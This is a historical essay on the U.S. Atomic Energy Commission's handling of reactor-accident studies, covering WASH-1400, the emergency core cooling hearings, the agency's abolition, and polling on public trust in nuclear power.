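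In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the study that became WASH-1400. The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the study because the agency's credibility was low. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But he thought that calculating consequences without probabilities would only produce another WASH-740. The project eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars.

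### Ramey's resistance

Much of what is known about the AEC's internal debate comes from a notebook kept by Tom Murley, a staff member assigned to help Rasmussen. Murley recorded that R. E. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, thought the new report would "bury WASH-740". Schlesinger told industry leaders that it would put the old study in perspective, and he expected it to show that existing reactors had far more protection than they needed. Levine, who came back to manage the project, thought the method could help regulators settle difficult technical questions, regardless of its effect on the AEC's reputation.

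James Ramey, the commissioner who had promised Congress the update in 1964, was the main obstacle. He did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until there were convincing estimates of their probability. Industry leaders went further and asked why anyone should study consequences at all if accidents proved very unlikely. The commissioners at first agreed to limit the work on consequences, and described the project as a study of probabilities and an "exploration of implications".

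Ramey's caution made some sense after the trouble over the 1965 update. But he also objected to the study showing any deaths at all. At a meeting in January 1973 he warned that it could be "like a successful operation where the patient died". When Ray pressed him, he replied, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." No honest study of reactor accidents could have met that standard, though Wellock treats the remark as a quip.

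Ramey liked the study's potential for publicity. He added a section comparing nuclear risks with familiar risks, such as those of cars, airplanes and elevators.

Ray had the better argument. She pointed out that if Rasmussen published only probabilities, somebody else could combine them with the consequences in WASH-740. Suppose that the AEC had announced that each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious meltdown. With 1,000 reactors, a critic could have combined this with the update's 45,000 deaths:

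1,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 45,000 = 45 deaths a year on average

This calculation is unfair because it treats every serious meltdown as the worst one possible. But to show that, the AEC needed its own estimate of how many people different accidents would kill.

At the end of May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough one. He put the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. In his worst case, 1,400 people would die soon after the accident, but this would happen only once in 10 billion years. For 1,000 reactors, that one scenario works out as:

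1,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 × 1,400 = 0.00014 deaths a year on average

That is about one death every 7,000 years. This figure leaves out later cancers and all the smaller accidents, so it is not a complete estimate of the risk either. But it was far more welcome than the first figure, and Ramey finally agreed to let the full study go ahead. He left the AEC a month later, when his term ended.

The coming release of the update had helped change the commissioners' minds. The public was about to read the figure of 45,000 deaths whether or not Rasmussen studied consequences, so refusing to study them would no longer keep such numbers out of the news. The EPA was also preparing its own study of reactor risk, which gave the AEC another reason to hurry. The disclosure probably helped make WASH-1400 more complete, but it did not cause the AEC to commission the study, which Rasmussen had already been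 working on for about a year.

Rasmussen's estimate of May 1973 rested more on judgment than on method, because he had done little of the fault-tree work. The AEC relied on him anyway. In September he told the Joint Committee that the worst-case figures in WASH-740 were "far from reality" and that he expected his own report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC began to state in its environmental assessments that his study would deal with the probability of Class 9 accidents. The agency, which in 1965 had used the fact that a study was unfinished as an excuse for telling the public nothing, was now using another unfinished study to reassure the public. When the draft of his study appeared in August 1974, it put the chance of a meltdown much higher than one in a million.

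### More disclosures

The AEC remained secretive after releasing the update. On 21 October 1973 an accident at the San Onofre plant in California shut the reactor down for months. Nader wrote in *Nuclear Power Plant Risks* that the utility told the AEC that day, but that the AEC broke its own rules by withholding the news until the *Los Angeles Times* reported it on 22 November. When the reporter asked why, an AEC official said, "I just don't have an answer for that." Nader was a leading critic of nuclear power, but it is hard to interpret the official's reply in the AEC's favor.

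The AEC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, went further. In August 1974 it decided to release all its minutes from the time Congress gave it legal status, along with its consultants' reports and any drafts it had discussed with outsiders. It would withhold only material that the law required it to protect. In *Release of ACRS Documents*, the committee's chairman, Stratton (1974), told Ray that this would give the public a fuller picture than the limited releases it had made under court orders and Freedom of Information requests.

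Stratton presented the decision as voluntary, but the committee had learned from those orders and requests that it could not count on keeping its papers private. The newer Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 had also set rules for the minutes of official panels. There is no direct evidence that the release of the update influenced the decision.

The committee still wanted its members to speak freely, so it deleted their names from the minutes of closed sessions and kept future deliberations private. This was a sensible compromise, since a reader could learn what concerns somebody had raised about a design. But the reader could not find out who had raised them and ask whether the problem had been solved.

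Releasing the papers did not ensure that the people most affected knew about them. On 10 November 1974, more than a year after the update's release, the *New York Times* ran a report about suppressed safety findings. The next day Caplan (1974), the president of an environmental group in Oswego, New York, wrote to the AEC's director of regulation. She wrote that, according to the newspaper, the AEC had suppressed information about reactor accidents because publishing it would have hurt plans for plants at Nine Mile Point and Oyster Creek. That explanation is narrower than Walker's, which is that officials feared for the growth of nuclear power as a whole.

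Oswego was eight miles from Nine Mile Point, which already had two reactors and was due to get a third. Caplan wanted the AEC to hold public hearings there on the revised WASH-740 before it granted two of the plants further licenses. She also asked it to withdraw the third plant's provisional license. She acknowledged that the AEC did not usually reopen such questions, but argued that the suppression of evidence justified an exception. The update could have informed the debate over whether to build these reactors if it had come out in 1965, but by 1974 her neighbors were arguing about whether to keep running them.

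### The end of the AEC

The AEC ceased to exist about ten weeks after Caplan wrote. The *Times* report cannot have caused its abolition, because President Ford had signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the agency, on 11 October 1974, a month before the report.

The 1973 release is a more plausible cause, but it came too late to have played more than a small role. The AEC had separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency in 1961 and moved them to different offices in 1963, because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it. By early 1972 even some members of the Joint Committee wanted to break up the agency. On 29 June 1973, only a few months after Cherry had threatened to sue, Nixon proposed replacing it with one body for energy research and another for nuclear regulation.

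Nixon's 1971 plan would have given a new department control of the AEC's research policy and funding but left the agency otherwise intact. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the plans changed because energy research had become more important and the government wanted to use the AEC's laboratories. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 added urgency. In November Nixon asked Congress to deal with the research agency and the nuclear regulator before the more controversial parts of his plan.

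The committee also said it wanted to separate regulation from promotion in response to "growing criticism" of the conflict between them. The update was a good example of that conflict, and its release may have strengthened the critics' case. But critics already had plenty of other evidence, including the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the hearings on emergency cooling, where opponents accused the AEC of silencing a witness from its own staff.

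Buck thinks the energy crisis mattered more than the conflict of interest, because it convinced people that no agency should work on only one source of energy. She was writing for the Energy Department, which inherited much of the AEC, and may have preferred the gentler explanation. Still, the timing supports her. Complaints about the conflict had circulated for more than a decade without ending the AEC, and Congress voted to abolish it within a year of the embargo.

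Chet Holifield, whose casual question had led to the update in 1964, introduced the House version of the bill at the administration's request. Ramey and Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists both testified in the Senate on 10 December 1973. Ralph Lapp, who had warned Americans about fallout in 1954, appeared the following March. In October 1974 the House approved the final text by 372 votes to 1.

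The AEC closed on 19 January 1975. About 6,300 of its employees went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration, and almost 2,000 went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, unlike the AEC, did not have to promote the industry it regulated. The new commission inherited Rasmussen's study, which was still a draft. In November 1974, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club had told the AEC that the draft seriously underestimated the dangers (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*).

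## How much of the public's distrust came from the secrecy?

Exposure of the AEC's secrecy turned some people against the agency, but polls suggest it explains little of the national decline in support for nuclear power. Support for nearby plants had already fallen sharply by 1971, two years before the AEC released its reactor-accident papers, and then held steady until at least 1975. The disclosures seem to have mattered most to activists and lawyers who were already following the subject.

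The clearest example is Caplan, who wrote to the AEC demanding new hearings the day after the *New York Times* report of November 1974. She said her neighbors in Oswego did not want "to be sacrificed to the needs of the power industry". The AEC had published its first accident study 17 years earlier, so the risk of a reactor accident killing thousands of people was already public knowledge. Caplan's new complaint was that the agency had hidden evidence from the people at risk. But she was already an environmental campaigner, and one letter cannot show whether she had trusted the AEC before the report.

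### Opinion after the fallout disclosures

Pollsters rarely, if ever, asked Americans whether they trusted the AEC. They usually asked whether people wanted more nuclear plants or would accept one nearby. The answers are an imperfect measure of trust in the AEC because they could also reflect a desire for cheap electricity or an objection to living near any kind of power plant.

The AEC's evasions about fallout may have damaged its reputation, but they had not turned many people against reactors by 1960. The AEC published its figures on the Bravo fallout in February 1955. A year later, in a survey cited by Walker, 69 percent of people had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community and 20 percent were apprehensive. In a national telephone survey in the spring of 1960, 64 percent favored using atomic power to produce electricity and 6 percent were against it.

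One reason may be that many Americans had not followed the story. On a discussion program in the archive of WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster, a panelist named Ubell cited surveys by the National Association of Science Writers and the AEC showing that at least a third of the nation had never heard of fallout from an atomic bomb. Those people could hardly have resented the AEC for hiding the effects of fallout.

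The fallout debate later hurt nuclear power. Walker traces the first local campaigns against reactors, in the early 1960s, partly to this debate, which had taught people to worry about radiation. Opponents of plants at Bodega Bay and at Ravenswood, in New York City, compared the dangers of reactors with those of fallout. Their main concern was radiation, although the AEC's habit of playing down fallout probably made its assurances about reactors less convincing.

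### Opinion before and after the reactor disclosures

The most useful polls for judging the effect of the 1973 release asked about a plant in the respondent's own area. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) screened about 230 surveys for the Department of Energy. An earlier review for the same department, *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), drew on more than 100. The table combines figures from both reviews with Walker's.

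| Date | Would accept a nearby plant | Would oppose it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 62% | – | Walker |
| 1969 | 50% | 27% | Walker |
| Early 1971 | 44% | 30% | Walker |
| 1971 | 57% | 25% | Rankin and colleagues |
| June 1973 | 56% | – | *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* |
| May 1974 | 55% | – | *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* |
| August 1975 | 55% | 32% | Rankin and colleagues |
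| August 1978 | 43% | 41% | Rankin and colleagues |
| June 1980 | 28% | 63% | Rankin and colleagues |

The two figures for 1971 differ by 13 points, probably because the pollsters worded their questions differently. As Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who analyzed 26 years of nuclear polls, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, "To a large extent, the result depends on how you ask the question." Looking at changes within Walker's polls and within the later ones is therefore safer than comparing the two groups.

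In Walker's polls, support fell by 18 points between 1967 and early 1971, while the 1965 update was still secret. In the later group of polls, it fell by only 2 points between 1971 and August 1975, although the AEC released the update in 1973 and the *Times* wrote about it in November 1974. A difference of less than about 4 points between two polls of 1,500 people each could plausibly be due to chance. Of the 29-point decline from 1971 to 1980, 27 points came after August 1975, although Rankin and colleagues describe the decline as steady. The pollsters changed the question's format after 1977, which may explain some of the later fall.

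Support for building more nuclear plants somewhere in the country was even steadier. It averaged about 54 percent in the years before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and Rankin and colleagues found no trend in the two main series, by the polling firms Harris and Cambridge Reports.

Support for nuclear plants did dip in one set of polls soon after the *Times* report. When the Opinion Research Corporation asked people how they felt about nuclear plants in general, 69 percent gave favorable answers in November 1974, 64 percent in February 1975 and 55 percent in April. The total drop is too large to be chance. But most of it came after February, and in late March a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled emergency cooling systems at one of its reactors. Unfavorable answers hardly changed (20, 22 and 21 percent), so people had mostly moved from favorable to unsure. In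 August, 75 percent gave favorable answers to a similar question from another firm. If the *Times* report did cause some of the dip, the effect was brief.

Harris also recorded a dip in April 1976, after three General Electric engineers quit to campaign against nuclear power and a safety engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission resigned, saying that all reactors were unsafe. These resignations resemble the release of the update, since both showed the public that experts had worries that officials had not disclosed. But Cambridge Reports polled in the same month and found no dip, so the Harris result may have been a fluke.

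The best evidence on trust itself comes from a 1976 Harris survey, reported by Firebaugh (1980) in *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, which asked people how much confidence they had in what various groups said about nuclear energy. The share answering "a great deal" was 58 percent for scientists, 39 percent for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 36 percent for the Energy Research and Development Administration, 34 percent for leading environmentalists and 22 percent for Ralph Nader. The AEC's two successors were therefore doing at least as well as its critics, though a safety regulator should want better than 39 percent. Their new names may have helped them. Harris's work also had a link to the industry. Ebasco Services, which engineered power plants, released the results of his 1975 survey, according to *Survey II of public and leadership attitudes toward nuclear power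 development*.

The disclosures may have reduced support for nuclear power even though the polls stayed steady, because the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973 and pushed opinion the other way. In 1973 supporters of nuclear power most often said they liked it because it was clean. After the embargo, they most often said that the country needed the energy. If some supporters turned against nuclear power because of the disclosures while other people came to support it because of the embargo, the totals would barely have moved.

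National polls also cannot detect a change of mind among a small number of people. Suppose one adult in ten read about the suppressed study and one in five of those readers turned against nuclear power. National support would fall by two points, which is too small a drop to distinguish from sampling error. But the people who changed their minds might include those who went to hearings, joined lawsuits and wrote to the AEC.

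### Vietnam, the environment and other causes

In the fall of 1969 a member of Glenn Seaborg's staff warned that the AEC was "in deep trouble with the public". Walker thinks critics gained ground partly because dangers made better headlines than safeguards, and because several nuclear controversies arose within a few years. He also blames a general disillusionment with government and science, largely the result of the Vietnam War. After hearing a scientist from Brookhaven debate radiation standards, a college student in Vermont said, "Dr. Bond sounds good but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Louis Roddis, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, said in 1970 that people had reason to be skeptical. He mentioned nerve gas, the pesticide DDT and X-rays from color televisions, whose dangers had all turned out to be more serious than the government first indicated.

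Official dishonesty therefore contributed to distrust of the AEC, but much of that dishonesty came from officials outside the agency. Some of the activists had also gained experience by protesting the Vietnam War. Firebaugh reports that 67 percent of the protesters at an antinuclear demonstration in May 1979 had been at least "somewhat active" against the war. Watergate is harder to assess because President Nixon resigned in August 1974, three months before the *Times* report. Support for nearby plants held up through both events, so neither seems to have changed many minds about reactors in the short run.

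Environmentalism fits the timing of the first decline better. In the late 1960s critics attacked nuclear plants for discharging warm water into rivers, releasing small amounts of radiation and producing waste that nobody knew how to dispose of. In November 1968 voters in Eugene, Oregon, overwhelmingly approved bonds for a nuclear plant. In May 1970, after some residents read antinuclear books, the city narrowly voted for a four-year moratorium.

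The AEC earned much of this distrust through public actions that its critics could object to without a leaked document. It was slow to regulate warm-water discharges, resisted the new environmental law and refused to let states set stricter radiation limits than its own. In early 1971 the *Washington Post* wrote that opposition to a proposed waste site in Kansas reflected "a basic distrust of the AEC".

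Disputes over where to build plants also grew as utilities ordered more of them, because each new plant gave more people a personal reason to object. According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a Harris poll of October 1978 was the firm's first to find a strong majority against having a nuclear plant in the community. Rankin and colleagues caution that people might have said the same about an aluminum smelter. But opposition to local nuclear plants rose by 9 points between 1975 and 1978, so respondents were objecting to more than industry in general.

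Cost could change opinion a lot, at least in theory. Harris found that support for a local plant swung by about 60 points as the imagined price of nuclear electricity fell from 20 percent above that of other power to 50 percent below it. But cost is a poor explanation for the decline in support in the late 1970s, because Rankin and colleagues found that beliefs about the economics of nuclear power became slightly more favorable between 1975 and 1979.

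The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had the clearest effect on national opinion. In the Cambridge Reports polls, support for building more plants fell from 50 percent just before the accident to 39 percent about two months later, while opposition rose from 32 to 44 percent. Unlike the release of the AEC's papers, the accident was known to almost everyone (96 percent of the public). But HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42 percent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and the same share said it had not affected their opinion.

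Many people also thought officials had been dishonest about the accident. In an April 1979 CBS poll, only 20 percent thought public officials had told people all they knew about the danger, while 55 percent thought the danger was greater than officials had said. Majorities in several polls accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger. People may have been more willing to believe this because of what they had learned about the AEC, but pollsters do not seem to have asked. The confusing official statements during the accident are a simpler explanation.

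Rankin and colleagues also tried to measure how much trust mattered compared with other beliefs. Using a survey from June 1980, they calculated how strongly each belief predicted whether someone would accept a nuclear plant within five miles, with the other beliefs held constant. Worry about plant safety had a weight of 0.28, and the belief that nuclear power would free America from Arab oil had 0.22. Trust in the government had less weight, with 0.13 for the belief that it did a good job of checking safety and 0.11 for confidence that it would see that plants were built safely.

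These weights probably understate the importance of trust, because a person who distrusts the inspectors has more reason to worry about safety. They also cannot show which belief came first. Someone who already disliked nuclear power may have been quicker to conclude that its regulators were doing a bad job.

### Why a cover-up might do lasting damage

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which is a reason to think that exposed secrecy is unusually harmful. His evidence came from a survey of 103 college students, which he later deposited in a data archive as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management* (1998). He gave the students 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant, some good and some bad, including one that said plant officials had covered up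 a potential safety problem. The students judged each item as if it were the only news they had heard, said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how strongly.

Bad news affected trust far more than good news did. In testimony to Congress, Kasperson (2011) noted that only one of the many trust-building events had even a moderate effect. That event was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. The students apparently cared more about having some control over the plant than about hearing that it was well run. Caplan wanted something similar when she asked for hearings near Oswego "so that the people at risk" could take part.

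Slovic's result makes it plausible that the AEC lost more trust by hiding the update than it could have regained by releasing it. But the survey is a limited guide to what happened in the 1970s. All the students read about the imaginary cover-up, whereas many Americans probably never heard of the real one. The students were also predicting their own reactions, which people don't always do well. And the bad news may have been more dramatic than the good news, since a cover-up is much more striking than a year without safety problems.

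People's existing opinions matter too. In the CBS poll after Three Mile Island, 69 percent of nuclear power's opponents and 44 percent of its supporters thought the danger was greater than officials had said, though both groups had heard the same officials. In 2004 the psychologists Poortinga and Pidgeon found an asymmetry like Slovic's when they surveyed British people about genetically modified food, but also that people with firm opinions mostly interpreted news to fit those opinions. A cover-up may therefore damage trust most among people who are undecided, as many were in the early 1970s.

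*The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) treats trust as one of several influences on whether people accept a risk. The public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as very risky but worries much less about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. Most radiation experts see less danger than the public does in nuclear power and waste, and more in X-rays and radon. Distrust of the nuclear authorities might help explain the fear of reactors, but it cannot explain why people worry so little about radon.

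Support for nuclear power can also recover regardless of trust. Bisconti Research's *Public opinion 2026* (2026) found that 77 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy and 23 percent opposed it. Bisconti has worked for the industry's trade association, and its figures include no undecided respondents, so they are not directly comparable with the polls of the 1970s. But only 5 percent were strongly opposed, which suggests that the old disclosures have little effect on opinion today.

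### Would the truth have frightened people anyway?

The AEC's officials kept the update quiet because they thought the numbers would cause alarm, and there is some evidence that they were right. In 1969 Sheldon Novick's book *The Careless Atom* prominently used the casualty figures that the AEC had published in 1957. The publisher advertised it with the line "Atoms for peace can blow us to pieces!" and it was in its fourth printing by January 1970. The update's figure of 45,000 deaths would have given the publisher even more alarming material.

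Research on how people judge risk gives another reason to expect alarm. Firebaugh describes a study in which members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of about 30 activities and technologies. When researchers asked two similar groups how many Americans each activity or technology would kill in an average year, both gave nuclear power the lowest estimate, 20 deaths in one group and 27 in the other. People seem to have been worried about a rare catastrophe, which is what Brookhaven's update described. An assurance that it was very unlikely might not have reassured them much.

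Some of the fear also had nothing to do with what the AEC disclosed. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, by an author at an industry group, uses polls to trace hopeful and frightening images of the atom back to the 1940s. In a January 1980 survey, 52 percent of Americans thought a nuclear plant could explode with a mushroom cloud like the one at Hiroshima. This is physically impossible, and the AEC had never hidden that.

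A candid report in 1965 would probably have frightened some people and helped the opponents of particular plants. But the response to the first study suggests the alarm would have been manageable. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate of 3,400 deaths, and three years later supporters of atomic electricity outnumbered opponents by about ten to one. The figures became a serious problem for the agency only when critics had many other complaints as well.

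The AEC also tended to confuse trust with popularity. A person could read an honest account of the worst possible accident, decide not to live near a reactor and still believe what the AEC said next. The agency mostly treated opposition as a misunderstanding that better publicity would fix. In the 1960s it renamed the "maximum credible accident" the "design basis accident" and the "hazards summary report" the "safety analysis report". The new names sounded less alarming but added no information about the hazards.

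In April 1979 a CBS poll asked whether officials who see a serious danger should tell people everything they know or hold some of it back if they fear a panic. Fifty-seven percent chose full disclosure and 38 percent chose holding some back. The case for holding back is strongest in an emergency like Three Mile Island, when a disorderly evacuation could kill people. The AEC had no such excuse in 1965, because its study concerned a hypothetical accident at a hypothetical reactor.

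## Did outside scrutiny find dangers that insiders had missed?

Secrecy can lose the public's trust, but a worse result would be an accident that outsiders could have prevented if they had known enough to spot the danger. Lapp's work on fallout is a poor test of whether outsiders can find dangers that insiders have missed, because the AEC had already measured the danger he reconstructed from published facts. Better evidence comes from the dispute over emergency cooling in American reactors, the AEC's second study of reactor accidents (WASH-1400), and the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl.

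### Emergency cooling

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water rushes out and the fuel starts to overheat. The emergency core cooling system is meant to flood or spray the core before it melts. After experts realized in 1966 that a melted core might breach the containment building, this system became the main protection for people nearby, although nobody had tried it in a working reactor.

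An AEC task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge issued its report in October 1967. Six of its members came from industry and five from institutions that the AEC funded, and Ergen warned that this mix could make the report too optimistic. According to Walker, the report was the first official acknowledgment that a loss of cooling water could lead to a breach of containment. But the task force also considered existing cooling systems good enough to rely on. The AEC left the findings out of its press release announcing the report and withdrew the report's number, which made copies harder to get.

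The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted much more research. The AEC instead let annual spending on water-cooled reactor safety fall from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, partly to pay for work on breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. LOFT, a reactor for testing emergency cooling in a real accident, fell about three years behind schedule.

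In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran a cheaper test on a small, electrically heated model. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the break. The test did not prove that real emergency systems would fail, because the model had only one cooling loop. A power reactor has two to four, which would have given the water other routes to the core. But nobody had predicted the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations engineers were using to show that those systems would work.

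Researchers at Oak Ridge also found problems with the cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Hot steam makes these tubes brittle, and if they shatter, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said the cladding would survive up to 2,700°F. At Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. The tubes could also swell by more than 100 percent, above the industry's limit of 60 percent, and block the channels between them.

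Insiders had made both discoveries, but the AEC was poorly placed to follow them up. Stephen Hanauer, who led a new task force on the problem, learned that the Idaho contractor was about to lay off eight of the 12 researchers on related work. It had also dismantled the test model and had no money to rebuild it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

The AEC tried to keep the results to itself. It did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on 26 May 1971. The publicity led Seaborg to ask the White House budget office to restore money for safety research, which years of advice from the AEC's own experts had not done. He got $2 million, though one of his senior managers thought the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

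On 19 June the AEC issued interim rules. The most important one required plant owners to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break. Hanauer's task force had not finished, and its members disagreed about whether the computer programs used for such calculations were reliable. Walker thinks the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, since it wanted to reassure licensing boards and the public.

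### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists said that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licenses. Three months later it attacked the interim rules, arguing that their 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs were highly inadequate. Walker writes that the July report contained no new information. The group had put a technical problem into terms that television news could use.

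Some insiders privately shared these doubts. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge, who had complained in 1965 that Brookhaven's accident study was too pessimistic, now told the AEC that cladding might still become brittle below 2,300°F. Morris Rosen of the AEC's staff had told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the programs could not predict what would happen after a large break in a pipe carrying cool water to the reactor. He did not expect anyone to solve the problem within a year.

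Outsiders had found it difficult to raise such questions when the AEC licensed individual plants. In one case, described in a court opinion published by Justia, opponents made 31 objections about radiation and safety. The licensing board rejected 17, the opponents dropped three, and the board scheduled one for a hearing. It treated the other ten as challenges to the AEC's general rules and put them aside.

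The AEC opened a national hearing on those rules in January 1972. About 60 citizens' groups took part as a single coalition, with the Union of Concerned Scientists providing technical expertise. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) said that no earlier hearing had let the public investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. Ford and Kendall had led the Union's work and had reason to stress its importance, but the scale of the hearing supports them. It lasted 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, even though the three people running it worked for the AEC.

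The coalition's best results came from questioning insiders under oath. It submitted 86 written questions to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had to answer 17. In its sworn reply, the committee agreed that the industry's main heating experiments did not demonstrate that emergency cooling worked (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972). It also agreed that the approved calculations did not always overestimate the cladding's temperature, and that one factor in them was arbitrary. It listed more than a dozen features of the calculations that nobody had proved cautious enough. The committee still thought that reactors could run without undue risk while research continued. The coalition had got the AEC's most respected experts to confirm these weaknesses in public, though it had not discovered them.

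The AEC published its final rule in the Federal Register on 4 January 1974. The temperature limit fell to 2,200°F, and a new limit allowed no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness to turn to oxide, which makes it brittle. Owners also had to account for swelling and bursting of the tubes, and for gaps between the fuel and the cladding that could leave more heat in the fuel. The advisory committee had recommended several changes of this kind in its answers to the coalition.

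The numbers came from insiders. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, traced both limits mainly to experiments by a researcher named Hobson. He oxidized pieces of cladding, cut rings from them and crushed the rings to see when they stopped bending and broke. The commissioners reasoned that nobody could calculate every stress on a fuel rod during an accident, so cladding that could still bend was the best guarantee against shattering.

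The AEC might eventually have tightened the rules without the hearings, because its advisers had always regarded the first version as temporary. But it had put them off for years while few outsiders were watching. The critics probably made the changes happen sooner, and they made it harder for the AEC to hide how much its experts disagreed.

Some of the critics' claims went too far. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island*, Ian Forbes, who had helped write the Union's 1971 report, decided by 1974 that the AEC had resolved the problem and became a supporter of nuclear power. Ralph Nader asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or make them run at lower power, and lost in court. The AEC pointed out that none of the experts he relied on had supported such a drastic step, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). When LOFT finally tested emergency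 cooling with a nuclear core in December 1978, the cladding stayed much cooler than the official calculations had predicted.

Later tests on the cladding were also mostly reassuring. Hache and Chung found that unused cladding with less than 17 percent oxidation survived sudden cooling when it was free to shrink, but had a much smaller margin when researchers held it at both ends, as parts of a real reactor might. In one French test a rod broke into pieces at about 16 percent oxidation, but it had reached roughly 2,430°F. The prediction that emergency cooling would probably fail therefore looks wrong, but the objection to a 2,300°F limit was reasonable.

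Insiders could also recognize a danger and still fail to act on it. While the hearings were under way, Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, recommended that the AEC discourage containments that use water or ice to condense escaping steam. This design allows the building to be smaller and cheaper, but he thought its safety disadvantages outweighed its advantages. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, replied that discouraging the design was an attractive idea but could end nuclear power, because so many plants already used it. His objection was about the future of the industry, which a safety regulator should not have had to protect. The public did not learn of this exchange until years later. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had containments of this type.

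### How WASH-1400 worked

The emergency cooling hearings focused on the sudden break of a reactor's largest pipe. Industry representatives had complained since the 1960s that such a break was unrealistic. "We can't simulate instantaneous double-ended breaks because things don't break that way," said Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry committee on safety research. He had an interest in less demanding rules, but a study by the AEC later gave his view some support.

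Norman Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and splits in two at each safety system, with one branch for the system working and one for it failing. A fault tree is used to calculate the probability of each failure.

Suppose that a small leak happens once in 1,000 years of running a reactor. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, and each pump has a one-in-100 chance of doing so. It also fails if an operator mistakenly turns it off, which happens three times in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the method is the same:

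chance that cooling fails ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.003 = 0.0031

chance of a meltdown ≈ 0.001 × 0.0031 = 0.0000031 a year

The chance of a meltdown from a small leak is about one in 320,000 per year. The operator's mistake accounts for 97 percent of that, so a third pump would barely help, but better training might help a lot. If a large pipe breaks only once in 10,000 years and the cooling system is as reliable as it is after a small leak, large breaks cause a tenth as many meltdowns as small leaks. One more branch covers the containment building. If it fails in one meltdown out of ten, a small leak leads to a major release of radioactivity about once in 3.2 million years.

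The real study needed thousands of such calculations for two plants. It put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that meltdowns were more likely than experts had expected, but that most of the accidents would do less harm than many people had thought. Small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the risk, and large pipe breaks mattered less than people had assumed. The study also drew attention to the danger of a plant losing all its electric power, but the commission did not issue a rule on that until 1988.

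Insiders made these discoveries, and they had far more staff and money than any group of critics. The advisory committee had already told the coalition in 1972 that every plant should have to analyze small breaks, but WASH-1400 showed much more clearly how important small breaks were.

### What the reviewers found

Outsiders found serious mistakes in the study. In 1975 a group organized by the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, concluded that the draft had greatly underestimated later cancer deaths. The draft had largely neglected the radiation people would receive over many years from contaminated ground. The final version, published that October, included a higher estimate.

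The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed the study. That year Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the study's summary made its conclusions look more certain than they were. Such a challenge would have been much harder a few years earlier, when the Joint Committee held a monopoly over atomic energy in Congress. The commission appointed seven experts with a range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

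Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain only that the study had understated its margin of error. It lacked data on many failures, used some incorrect statistical methods, and dismissed fires and earthquakes too quickly. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever prove that the chance of a meltdown was well below the upper limit already known from operating experience.

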